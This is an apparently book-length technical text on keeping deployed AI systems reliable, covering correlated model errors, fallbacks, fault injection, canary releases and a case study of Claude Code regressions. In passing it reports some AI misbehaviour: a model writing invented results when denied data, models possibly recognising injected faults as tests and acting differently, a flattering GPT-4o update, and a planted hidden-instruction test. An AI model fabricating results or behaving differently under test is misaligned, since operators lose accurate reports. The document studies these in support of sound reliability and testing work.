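Majority votes among newer models run into the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, though with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs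 from 3.0% to 8.1%. Any vote or router that selects one of the models' answers can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of that set.

A fallback between models also depends on a grader to detect when the main model has failed, and the grader may make the same errors as that model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how much the errors of models used as graders overlap. On one benchmark, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

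If two models each fail on 5% of cases and their failures have correlation r, both fail on a share of

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

of cases. This is 2.2% when r is 0.42 and 0.6% when r is 0.07. A weaker grader may therefore add more than a second leading model, if its own error rate is low enough. The correlations may well differ on other tasks, and the experiment does not establish what causes them.

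An operator can measure how often the two models fail together by running both on the same labelled requests. If each fails on 100 of 2,000 requests, independent failures would overlap on about five (100 × 100 / 2,000). An overlap near 50 would mean that the fallback succeeds on only half of the requests the primary model fails. Some requests are hard for any model, which raises the overlap even when nothing else connects the two. This makes no difference to the operator, because users with those requests get a bad response from either model.

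A second provider is still useful during outages, because two companies' servers are less likely to go down on the same day than their models are to misread the same question, unless both companies rent capacity from the same cloud. To protect against wrong answers, the operator needs a fallback that works differently from the main model. For example, the retailer could display a price from its database without using a model. Conventional software often falls back to a reduced service. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes how Google Search looks through a smaller part of its index when overloaded. Google recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise the reduced version, because code that nobody uses often doesn't work.

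### Falling back to an older model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a fallback for risky requests. Automated classifiers check each request, and when they flag one in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 may answer it. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a blocked request returns a refusal with the category of the classifier that blocked it. If developers have named Opus 4.8 as the fallback in advance, Anthropic's servers retry the request on that model and label the response. Developers who retry the request themselves receive a credit that lowers the price of the retry.

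At first, Anthropic did not notify anyone that it was limiting how effective Fable 5's answers were for requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. These requests now also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. A user who gets a weaker answer without notice may blame the prompt or the main model, and a developer will find nothing in the logs to correct that impression.

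The main drawback is that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic puts the fallback rate at fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, but some kinds of work trigger it far more often. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, one of several benchmarks on which independent testers tried to evaluate Fable 5.

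The later Opus 5 models have a similar fallback, and Anthropic explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A web page can therefore set off a fallback even if the user's request is harmless. A company that builds on such a model should log which model gave each response and test its prompts on both the main model and the fallback. Otherwise an increase in fallbacks will look like an unexplained drop in quality.

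This design requires the classifiers to recognise the requests they should flag, and Opus 4.8 to be less dangerous with those requests. The two models do not have to make different mistakes. Using an older version to correct a newer one's mistakes is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for signs that a new version would get a request wrong when the old version had got it right. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates. The tests used small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the signs require access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model do not usually have.

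### When every case needs a person at once

People make more varied mistakes than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But a person can handle only a few cases at a time, and a common-cause failure can produce thousands.

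Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this limit during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

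Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, cars or staff, but invented figures can show how such a backlog grows. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours. Those 100 requests an hour keep fewer than two people busy, so a team of five seems more than enough. In a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. Five people can answer 300 requests an hour, which is as many as 50 moving cars produce. The fleet therefore settles with about 50 cars moving and 950 waiting. Keeping all 1,000 on the road would take more than 100 people, and few companies would pay that many to wait for a rare event.

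Even a large team might have struggled to free the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to that.

Human handover can therefore deal with scattered failures, but there are usually too few people to handle a common-cause one. The operator can prepare by reducing the number of decisions people have to make. In a power cut, one person could confirm that the lights are out across a whole district, and every car there could use the answer. Waymo chose a similar remedy, an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they need less help. But a mistaken report would then mislead every car in the district. Similarly, if a support team approves a thousand similar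 refunds with one click, a mistake in that decision could affect all of them.

The operator also needs a rule for when the system should stop taking new work. A simple rule is to stop before the expected wait reaches the longest time a case can safely wait. If 150 cases are in the queue and staff clear 300 an hour, a new case will wait half an hour. That may be acceptable for a refund, but not for a car at a junction.

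A deployed AI system needs a safe way to stop. A car that halts in the middle of a junction blocks traffic, and an agent that halts halfway through a task may leave a customer charged for an order that nobody will send. During a power cut, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

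## Testing recovery by injecting failures

A fallback that has not been used since launch may not work when the operator needs it. Operators can test it by deliberately causing a failure when staff are ready to respond. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it regularly on live systems.

The best-known early tool is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Netflix's engineers wrote it around 2010, when the company was moving to rented cloud servers, any of which could disappear without warning. Chaos Monkey gave teams a strong reason to build services that survived the loss of a server, and if a service failed anyway, the people who could repair it were at work.

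Google began its Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006. Yury Niño's slides for Google describe engineers who plan real and fictitious outages to test how other teams respond. These exercises test people as well as software. In some, the planners remove the staff who know a system best, which shows whether anyone else can repair it.

### The steps of an experiment

Suppose the retailer wants to know how its assistant copes when the stock database stops responding. An experiment has seven steps.

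1. Define normal behaviour. On an ordinary day, 99.9% of responses about stock are acceptable.
2. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Without the database, the assistant will tell customers that it cannot check stock, and at least 95% of its responses will be acceptable.
3. Choose a fault. Calls to the stock database hang until they time out.
4. Limit the exposure. The fault affects 2,000 responses. Even if all of them were bad, they would use only about 7% of the four-week error budget of 28,000.
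5. Set a stop rule. The engineers end the test at the 101st confirmed bad response, because the hypothesis has then failed. They also end it if the assistant sells an item without checking stock.
6. Run the experiment, with someone watching who can switch the fault off.
7. Compare the results with those of similar conversations without the fault, fix any problems and test again.

Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends running failure-injection experiments at least monthly. For each scenario, the operator should write down which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. The experiment can also show whether a circuit breaker opens when it should.

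Chaos engineers prefer to experiment on the live service because a copy never receives quite the same traffic, but Niño's method uses a pre-production copy. A copy is the better place to start testing an agent that can move money, since engineers can connect the copy to a fake payment system. The stock experiment is easier to justify on live traffic because a failed lookup changes nothing in the database.

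### Comparing runs when outputs vary

If a web page fails as soon as an engineer disconnects its database, the cause is fairly clear. But an agent that fails during a fault-injection experiment might have failed anyway, so the operator needs to run the same tasks repeatedly, both with and without the fault.

For example, an operator might run 100 tasks once in each condition and get these results:

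| | Succeeds with the fault | Fails with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the fault | 79 | 11 |
| Fails without the fault | 1 | 9 |

Success falls from 90% to 80%. The standard error of this 10-point drop depends mainly on the 12 tasks whose result changed:

√(0.12 − 0.10²) / √100 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

If the two conditions used different tasks, the standard error would be 5 points, and matching the precision of the paired test would take about 227 tasks per condition. One task succeeded only with the fault present, though the fault probably did not help. Repeating each task several times in both conditions shows how often results change by chance.

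Runs without a fault should still pass through the injection software, which might itself slow the agent or alter its messages. Comparing two sets of these runs shows how much results vary when no fault is injected. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to the first model call in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average, and the median increase was 14 seconds. The delay may have changed what the agents did next, but ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the increase, and it is hard to tell how much without comparing two sets of fault-free runs.

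A grader's false alarms matter less in these comparisons because they occur in both conditions. The difference between the two flag rates equals the true difference in the rate of bad responses multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the retailer's grader this factor is 0.89, so a 10-point rise in bad responses appears as an 8.9-point rise in flags. This holds only if the fault leaves the grader's error rates unchanged. For example, a grader that misses more bad answers when they are short would understate the harm from a fault that cuts answers short.

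### Choosing faults by the harm they could cause

An operator cannot test every possible fault, and choosing at random may miss the most harmful ones. Niño chooses faults with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, draws a diagram showing which parts of the system give commands and what feedback they receive, and then asks how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a needed command, give one it should not, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too early or too late. Each unsafe command suggests a hypothesis to test.

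One hazard in Niño's banking example is that the software between the agent and the bank times out while the agent is still trying to complete a transaction. Her test delays calls to the bank's systems by five seconds while many customers use the agent, and engineers then check whether the agent's logs disagree with the bank's systems. In another test, they give the agent text with a hidden instruction to print the last ten queries. Niño proposes these tests but reports no results, so they do not show that STPA finds more problems than random injection would.

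*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting from an outcome and working backward to the faults that could prevent it, a principle from research on distributed databases. If a correct refund depends on the order record and the refund policy, the operator can corrupt each separately and then both together.

### Where faults enter

Engineers can inject faults wherever information enters or moves through an agent system. Iannillo (2025) placed the injector between an agent and its tools in ChaosLLM, an early version of this method. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to systems of several agents. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues covers model calls, tool calls and messages, but its list of faults includes none for memory.

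| Location | A fault that raises an error | A fault that passes as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The provider refuses the call because of a usage limit | The answer stops after 30% of its length |
| Tool result | The tool times out | The tool reports success but has changed nothing |
| Message between agents | The message never arrives | Some of the evidence is missing |
| Memory | The stored notes do not load | A note gives the customer's previous address |
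| Retrieved document | The index is offline | The index returns last year's refund policy |

Agents tend to cope better with faults that raise an error than with faults that affect the quality of the data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve kinds of tool fault. When the tool failed to run properly, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of every 10 tests on average, depending on the fault. When the fault affected data quality, they passed between 4.2 and 5.2.

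A failure is also easier to notice when it produces an error. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected 15,882 faults into messages between agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, and compared the results with matching runs without faults. About 80% of the faulted runs failed. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. When the worker agent's evidence never reached the next agent, every failure gave an immediate sign. Zhou and colleagues sometimes counted a run as a failure because the evidence was incomplete, even when the final answer was correct, so their failure rate is higher than the one a user would see.

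When an agent repeats a false value, the remedy depends on whether it had already seen evidence against that value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline agent to change a reservation. The injector blocks the change but returns a success message. One agent reads the unchanged reservation before confirming the change to the customer, and another reads it only afterward. In 44 of 1,191 runs with injected faults, the agent relied on the false information and saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs and afterward in 27. If the evidence arrives too late, the operator can add code that reads the reservation back before the agent replies. An agent that ignores evidence it has already seen probably needs a different prompt or model.

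### A fault mix drawn from bug reports

Many experiments use faults that their designers consider likely. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its faults from bug reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The team collected discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories and kept 57,240 after filtering. GPT-4o classified each thread by the type of failure and how long it lasted, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand.

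About three quarters of the threads did not describe a failure, so the fault mix is based on 13,824 usable reports. Of these, 71% concerned explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results, and 10% delays or calls that never returned. In 91% of the reports, the failure was permanent, meaning it would recur on every call until someone fixed the cause.

The experiment used a program called MCP-Injector, which sits between the agent and its tools and can replace, alter or delay the tools' results. Iannillo and colleagues gave 25 tasks to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They ran each combination of task, model and framework three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with injected faults. GPT-4o mini scored the resulting 1,350 runs for quality.

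The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the fault injector idle to 3.23 with it active, a drop of 60%. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% with the injector idle. An operator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the injector active, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Without these runs, the drop is 67%. One agent did every unit conversion from memory instead of using the tool it was supposed to use, and still scored 9.3 for task completion.

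The experiment gave no evidence that the larger model tolerated faults better. The models differed by an estimated −0.009 in the share of their normal score they kept, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.39 to 0.37) is wide enough that the larger model could still have a real advantage or disadvantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs with faults and the smaller one 95.6%, which could also be due to chance. The framework seemed to matter more, but agents in different frameworks made different numbers of tool calls and so encountered different numbers of faults.

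Both models belong to one family, so the result may not apply to other models, including the leading commercial ones. People rarely file bug reports about problems that disappear on a second attempt, and only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent, so operators can learn almost nothing from the experiment about how much retries help. If a tool stays broken, the task may be impossible for any agent, so part of the 60% drop is probably due to the loss of the tool rather than how well the agent handled it. Operators who have their own incident records can use them to choose a more suitable mix of faults.

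### What affects an agent's recovery

ReliabilityBench includes more temporary faults, such as short timeouts and usage limits. Gupta tested two designs, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model review its own failures. With roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls failing, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler design, is more robust. But the gap in recovery rates is about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 9, so chance could explain it.

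AgentChaos, a test kit from 2026, alters the model's responses instead of the tools'. It intercepts each response on its way to the agent, so developers can test an agent without changing its code. Its 65 fault settings include single faults, faults on every call, faults on 30% of calls, and bursts that affect the first three calls. In tests of five agent systems with four models, cutting responses short did more harm than outright errors. The agents usually detected those errors and retried the calls.

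One of these systems, MapCoder, passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, faults reduced its success rate by 46 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The three other systems tested on HumanEval lost 15 to 24 points. In the figures on the AgentChaos project site, MapCoder is the most fragile with every model, but the order of the other three changes. MAD, in which agents debate an answer, is the most fragile of those three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2. These figures contradict the site's claim that the systems rank in the same order whichever model they use.

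Zhou and colleagues also found that the arrangement of agents mattered more than the model. In two of their workflows, the worker agent's evidence reached the deciding agent by a single route, and only about 3% of faulted runs succeeded. In the third, a second copy of the evidence went straight to the deciding agent, and 53% succeeded. The second copy was sent before the injector could alter it, so the experiment shows the benefit of a backup route that the fault cannot reach. When the same fault affected every route, attempts to recover the evidence failed.

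Some agents recovered because they had a chance to look again. In 110 runs of the website administration tasks, one of the tool's results never arrived. In 82 of these runs, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The way an error reaches a model can also change what the model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Software normally returns an error as the tool's result. When a temporary error arrived this way, five of the first six models tested retried the call at most 37% of the time, although retrying was the right action. When the software instead removed the failed call and described the error in the user's message, the same five models almost always acted correctly.

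This change made another model, Llama-3.3-70B, much less likely to stop when an error was impossible to fix. The model correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the normal delivery, but in only 2% when the software removed the failed call and added a note with advice. Keeping the failed call and putting the same note in a new user message raised this to 100%. This method also improved success on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It did not measurably improve results on Loud/Quiet, a test that scores the result of a longer conversation.

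Woo and colleagues also denied a coding agent access to the data it needed. With the added notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, Qwen3-32B wrote a file of invented results in three of its six runs. The notes include an instruction to retry after a temporary error, which is safe only if repeating the call does no harm. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' tool actions, covers a related problem.

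### Planting a known regression

Operators can also test their monitoring by planting a known regression (a change that makes the system worse, as a faulty update might) and measuring how long the people on duty take to notice it. The retailer could put the wrong refund period in the system prompt, load last month's retrieval index or serve a smaller model under the usual name. Google's DiRT exercises include a similar test, in which engineers start services with known bugs.

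The operator should first calculate how quickly its monitoring ought to catch the regression. Suppose people read 1,000 random responses a day, the normal rate of bad responses is 0.1%, and five bad responses in a day trigger an alert. False alarms would then occur about once every nine months. A regression that raises the rate to 0.5% would trigger the alert on about 56% of days, and would have a 96% chance of triggering it within four days. If a week passes without an alert, chance is unlikely to be the reason. The alert may be going to an address nobody checks, or the readers may not recognise the planted mistake as wrong.

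Planting many regressions lets a team estimate how many real ones its monitoring misses. If the monitoring catches 15 of 20 planted regressions, its estimated detection rate is 75%, though with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If it also catches six real regressions over the same period, the best estimate is that eight occurred and it missed two. This assumes that real regressions are as easy to catch as planted ones. Real ones are probably harder to catch, because the person who plants a regression usually chooses an error that others will recognise.

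Planted mistakes can also measure a grader's sensitivity. Staff can write 200 bad replies, mix them with the real ones that the grader reads and count how many of the 200 it flags. They should keep these replies, and any planted regression that could cause serious harm, away from customers. But if customers never see a regression, the test cannot show whether their complaints would have revealed it.

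Noticing a regression is also easier than identifying its cause. The diagnostic methods tested on AgentChaos identified the correct fault type less than 53% of the time, and detected shortened responses only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs for testing such methods, with ten types of fault and matching runs without faults. An operator should record separately when staff first notice a planted regression and when they find its cause.

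### What fault injection cannot test

An experiment covers only faults that someone has thought of or that have already happened. Iannillo and colleagues used bug reports to look beyond their own ideas, but their program still does not inject incomplete results or changes to a tool's data format. Language models can suggest more faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) used one to introduce bugs into OpenStack, a cloud computing system. The model rewrote the code that handles a particular error, and no engineer had to define the change in advance. However, some of the bugs it produced may stop a service from starting, which does not test how a smaller defect spreads. The model's suggestions also come from patterns in its training data, so it may miss unfamiliar faults, as an engineer would.

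Flaws in the model itself are harder to imitate. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a tool that can introduce errors at any chosen place and time in a running model. Operators can use such a tool to study hardware faults, but corrupting a few numbers is unlikely to produce a model that answers fluently and misreads one clause of a refund policy. Researchers can train a model to make a mistake they choose, but it may not resemble the mistakes that arise unnoticed in ordinary training. Operators can still test how they respond to wrong answers by inserting them directly, although this does not reveal which wrong answers their own model will give.

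A model may also recognise an injected fault as a test and behave differently. MCP-Injector labels the responses it alters so that logging software can tell them from real ones, but the model should not see these labels. Repeating one invented error message in every test may also help the model recognise the test, so it is better to copy messages from real outages. When a similar outage occurs later, the operator can compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in the test. If the agent retried twice in the test but 40 times in the outage, the test did not predict its behaviour well.

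## Releasing changes in stages and detecting harm

Most regressions come from updates meant to improve the system. An operator can limit the harm by releasing each update to a few users first and checking for damage before expanding the release. Suppose an update spoils 10% of the retailer's million daily responses. If every customer receives it at once, it uses up the four-week budget of 28,000 bad responses in under seven hours, but if only 5% of customers receive it, the budget lasts more than five days.

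Even a small edit to a prompt can do harm. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested additions to prompts on two small open models. Stronger instructions about output format helped both models extract data in a strict format. But when Commey appended generic rules to the user's prompt, one model passed only 9 of 30 cases on a test of answers with citations, down from 26.

### What each stage can reveal

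A cautious release has six stages. The last column suggests who should be able to stop the release at each one.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who may stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Known kinds of failure, at no risk to users | Requests that nobody thought to include | The test software |
| Replay on recorded traffic | How the new version answers real requests | How users react to the new answers | The engineer who compares the answers |
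| Internal use | Awkward behaviour in long sessions | Problems with customers' data and habits | Any member of staff |
| Canary release | Harm to real users, compared with the old version | Rare or slow faults | The monitoring software or the engineer on duty |
| Waiting period | Faults that build up, and complaints that arrive late | Errors that neither graders nor users notice | The engineer on duty or the head of support |
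| Full release | Problems at full load or in small groups of users | The cause, if no users remain on the old version | The engineer on duty |

For the offline stage, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, prompt templates, retrieval method or document collection changes. The operator checks the new outputs for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, because the wording will differ from run to run. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) points out that a fix can do well on such a set and still do worse on the unusual documents that customers send.

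In a replay, the new version answers copies of real requests, but users never see its answers. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls this a shadow deployment when the copies come from live traffic. Recorded conversations are harder to replay than single questions, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first reply. If the new version is an agent, engineers must also prevent it from repeating real actions, such as sending a payment a second time. They can give it recorded tool results instead of running the tools, but no recorded result exists if it calls a tool that the old version didn't.

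A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's second SRE book, describes a faulty version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic. The service's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation, so the operator needs separate figures for each version. Google advises running one canary at a time and judging it by no more than about a dozen measures. It also warns against replacing the old version completely and then comparing this week's results with last week's, since users behave differently from day to day.

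Running the versions side by side can still mislead. A bad canary can slow a database that both versions use, so both get worse together. Google therefore recommends checking the canary against the service's SLOs as well as against the old version. A canary is also harder to judge when an operator has retrained the model because users' requests are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that requests may keep changing during the canary, and that the same change may have corrupted the new version's training data. Researchers have given this problem little formal study.

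For long jobs, Google recommends running a canary for at least as long as one job takes, with the same version handling every step. An agent that works for three hours therefore needs a canary of at least three hours. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers for withdrawing an agent update, including leaked data and an abnormal pattern of tool calls. For example, a refund agent that suddenly looks up twice as many customer records deserves attention even if its replies look normal.

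There is little published evidence on how many incidents canaries prevent. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This figure is the company's own and concerns conventional software.

### Who decides whether to continue

Software can decide whether a build moves forward when the test results are clear. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that works with several agents. The gate measures task success, memory of earlier turns, speed, safety and the share of answers that cite evidence when they should. It passes a build that meets all five targets, rejects one that falls below 70% of any target, and refers anything in between to the engineers.

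Over 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases, the gate rejected two builds. Both failed the evidence measure and would have passed without it. The study covers one system before public release, so it does not show how many regressions the gate would miss once customers use the system. The gate's targets are also loose. The assistant normally completed 92% to 95% of tasks, but the target was 80%, so a build could get much worse and still pass. Requiring each build to do about as well as the current version would prevent this.

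When it is unclear whether a release is causing harm, the operator should make stopping it easier than continuing. The engineer on duty should be able to halt a canary release without permission, but restarting it should require a second person's approval. Otherwise, a release with a promised date tends to continue while people discuss the evidence.

### How many responses a canary needs

The number of responses needed depends on how small a regression the operator wants to detect. Suppose p₁ is the old version's rate of bad responses and p₂ is the new version's. The number of graded responses needed for each version is about

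n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. The table applies the formula to the retailer, with a canary that serves 50,000 responses a day.

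| Rise in bad responses | Graded responses per version | Time if software grades every canary response | Time if people read 1,000 a day per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 4 hours | 8 days |
| 1% to 1.24% | 30,000 | 14 hours | 30 days |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 38 hours | 11 weeks |

These times are optimistic. The formula assumes a grader that makes no mistakes, but the retailer's automatic grader raises false alarms, which add noise to both versions' figures. With that grader, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% would take about 870,000 responses per version, or more than 17 days of the canary. The formula also assumes that responses are independent, but 20 replies to one customer may all fail for the same reason. The operator should therefore assign each customer to a single version and calculate the margin of error by treating each customer, rather than each reply,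 as one observation.

A canary is also a poor way to find rare severe failures. If an update leaks a customer's address once in a million responses, the canary has only about a 5% chance of producing a leak on a given day. Reviewing the change and building separate safeguards against leaks help more than extending the canary.

### Looking at the results early

The sample sizes above assume that the operator tests the results once, at the end. But engineers want to check the results throughout the day, and each extra check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If they apply the 5% test ten times at even intervals and stop at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

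A sequential test lets engineers check the results repeatedly while limiting the chance of a false alarm. Suppose they grade equal numbers of responses from the old and new versions. If the two versions are equally good, each bad response is equally likely to come from either one. If 1.5% of the new version's responses are bad and 1% of the old one's are, 60% of the bad responses should come from the new version. The engineers start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each bad response from the new version and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each one from the old version. They stop the release if the score ever reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the chance of stopping the release is at most 1 in 20, however often the engineers check.

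With a real rise from 1% to 1.5%, the score reaches 20 after an average of about 6,000 responses per version, close to the 6,100 that a single test for harm alone would need. When the fault is worse than expected, the score needs far fewer responses, and a rise to 10% stops the release after about 190 per version.

Netflix uses sequential tests for its streaming software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two canaries with faults. The test took about 65 seconds to detect a longer delay before videos started, and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Its engineers had also been repeating tests designed to be run only once, which produced too many false alarms.

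Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of delays instead of the average, because an update can leave the average unchanged while making the longest waits worse. They also end the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since a test of a harmless update might otherwise never end. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses another Netflix example to show that adjusting for known differences between devices can shorten a canary further.

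Operators of an AI service will rarely be able to tell within 11 seconds whether a change is causing harm. Netflix's software records whether a video starts, and a very large number of videos start every minute. But if an AI service gives a customer the wrong refund period, the error is detected only after a person or a program grades the reply.

### Faults that affect few requests

A fault can seriously affect some users while barely changing the overall failure rate. Suppose an update raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points for requests that combine two discount codes, which make up 0.8% of all requests. The overall rate rises by 0.8% × 30 = 0.24 points, from 1% to 1.24%. Detecting this increase takes about 30,000 responses per version.

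Among the discount requests alone, failures rise from 1% to 31%. About 30 graded responses per version are enough to detect this, and a canary release serving 5% of traffic receives that many discount requests in under two hours. Comparing the versions by segment, such as language, product or length of conversation, can find the fault with a thousandth of the grading needed when all requests are compared together.

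Checking many segments brings back the problem of false alarms. With 50 independent segments and a 5% test in each, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.1% test in each segment instead keeps the overall chance below 5%. The discount fault would then take fewer than 60 responses per version to detect. Choosing the segments is harder, because a comparison can show only differences that somebody thought to record. The choice of what the canary measures also matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, had passed its A/B test.

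### The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads, writes and runs code. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the product. These changes also affected Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and Cowork, an assistant built on that kit. The company found no fault in the programming interface that other businesses use to access its models.

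In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic knew from its tests that quality would drop, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

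The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored work, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

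This update had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the software displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When the company later gave the faulty code and the related repositories to its review tool, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

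The third change added one instruction to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the instruction limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic released it with the new model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

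A drop of this size is easy to miss. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, but suppose a model falls from 80% to 77% on a set of coding tasks, and one task in ten changes its result between versions. An operator who runs the same tasks on both versions needs about 860 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a test set that runs on every change. Even with 200 cases, the operator would miss this drop almost three times out of four.

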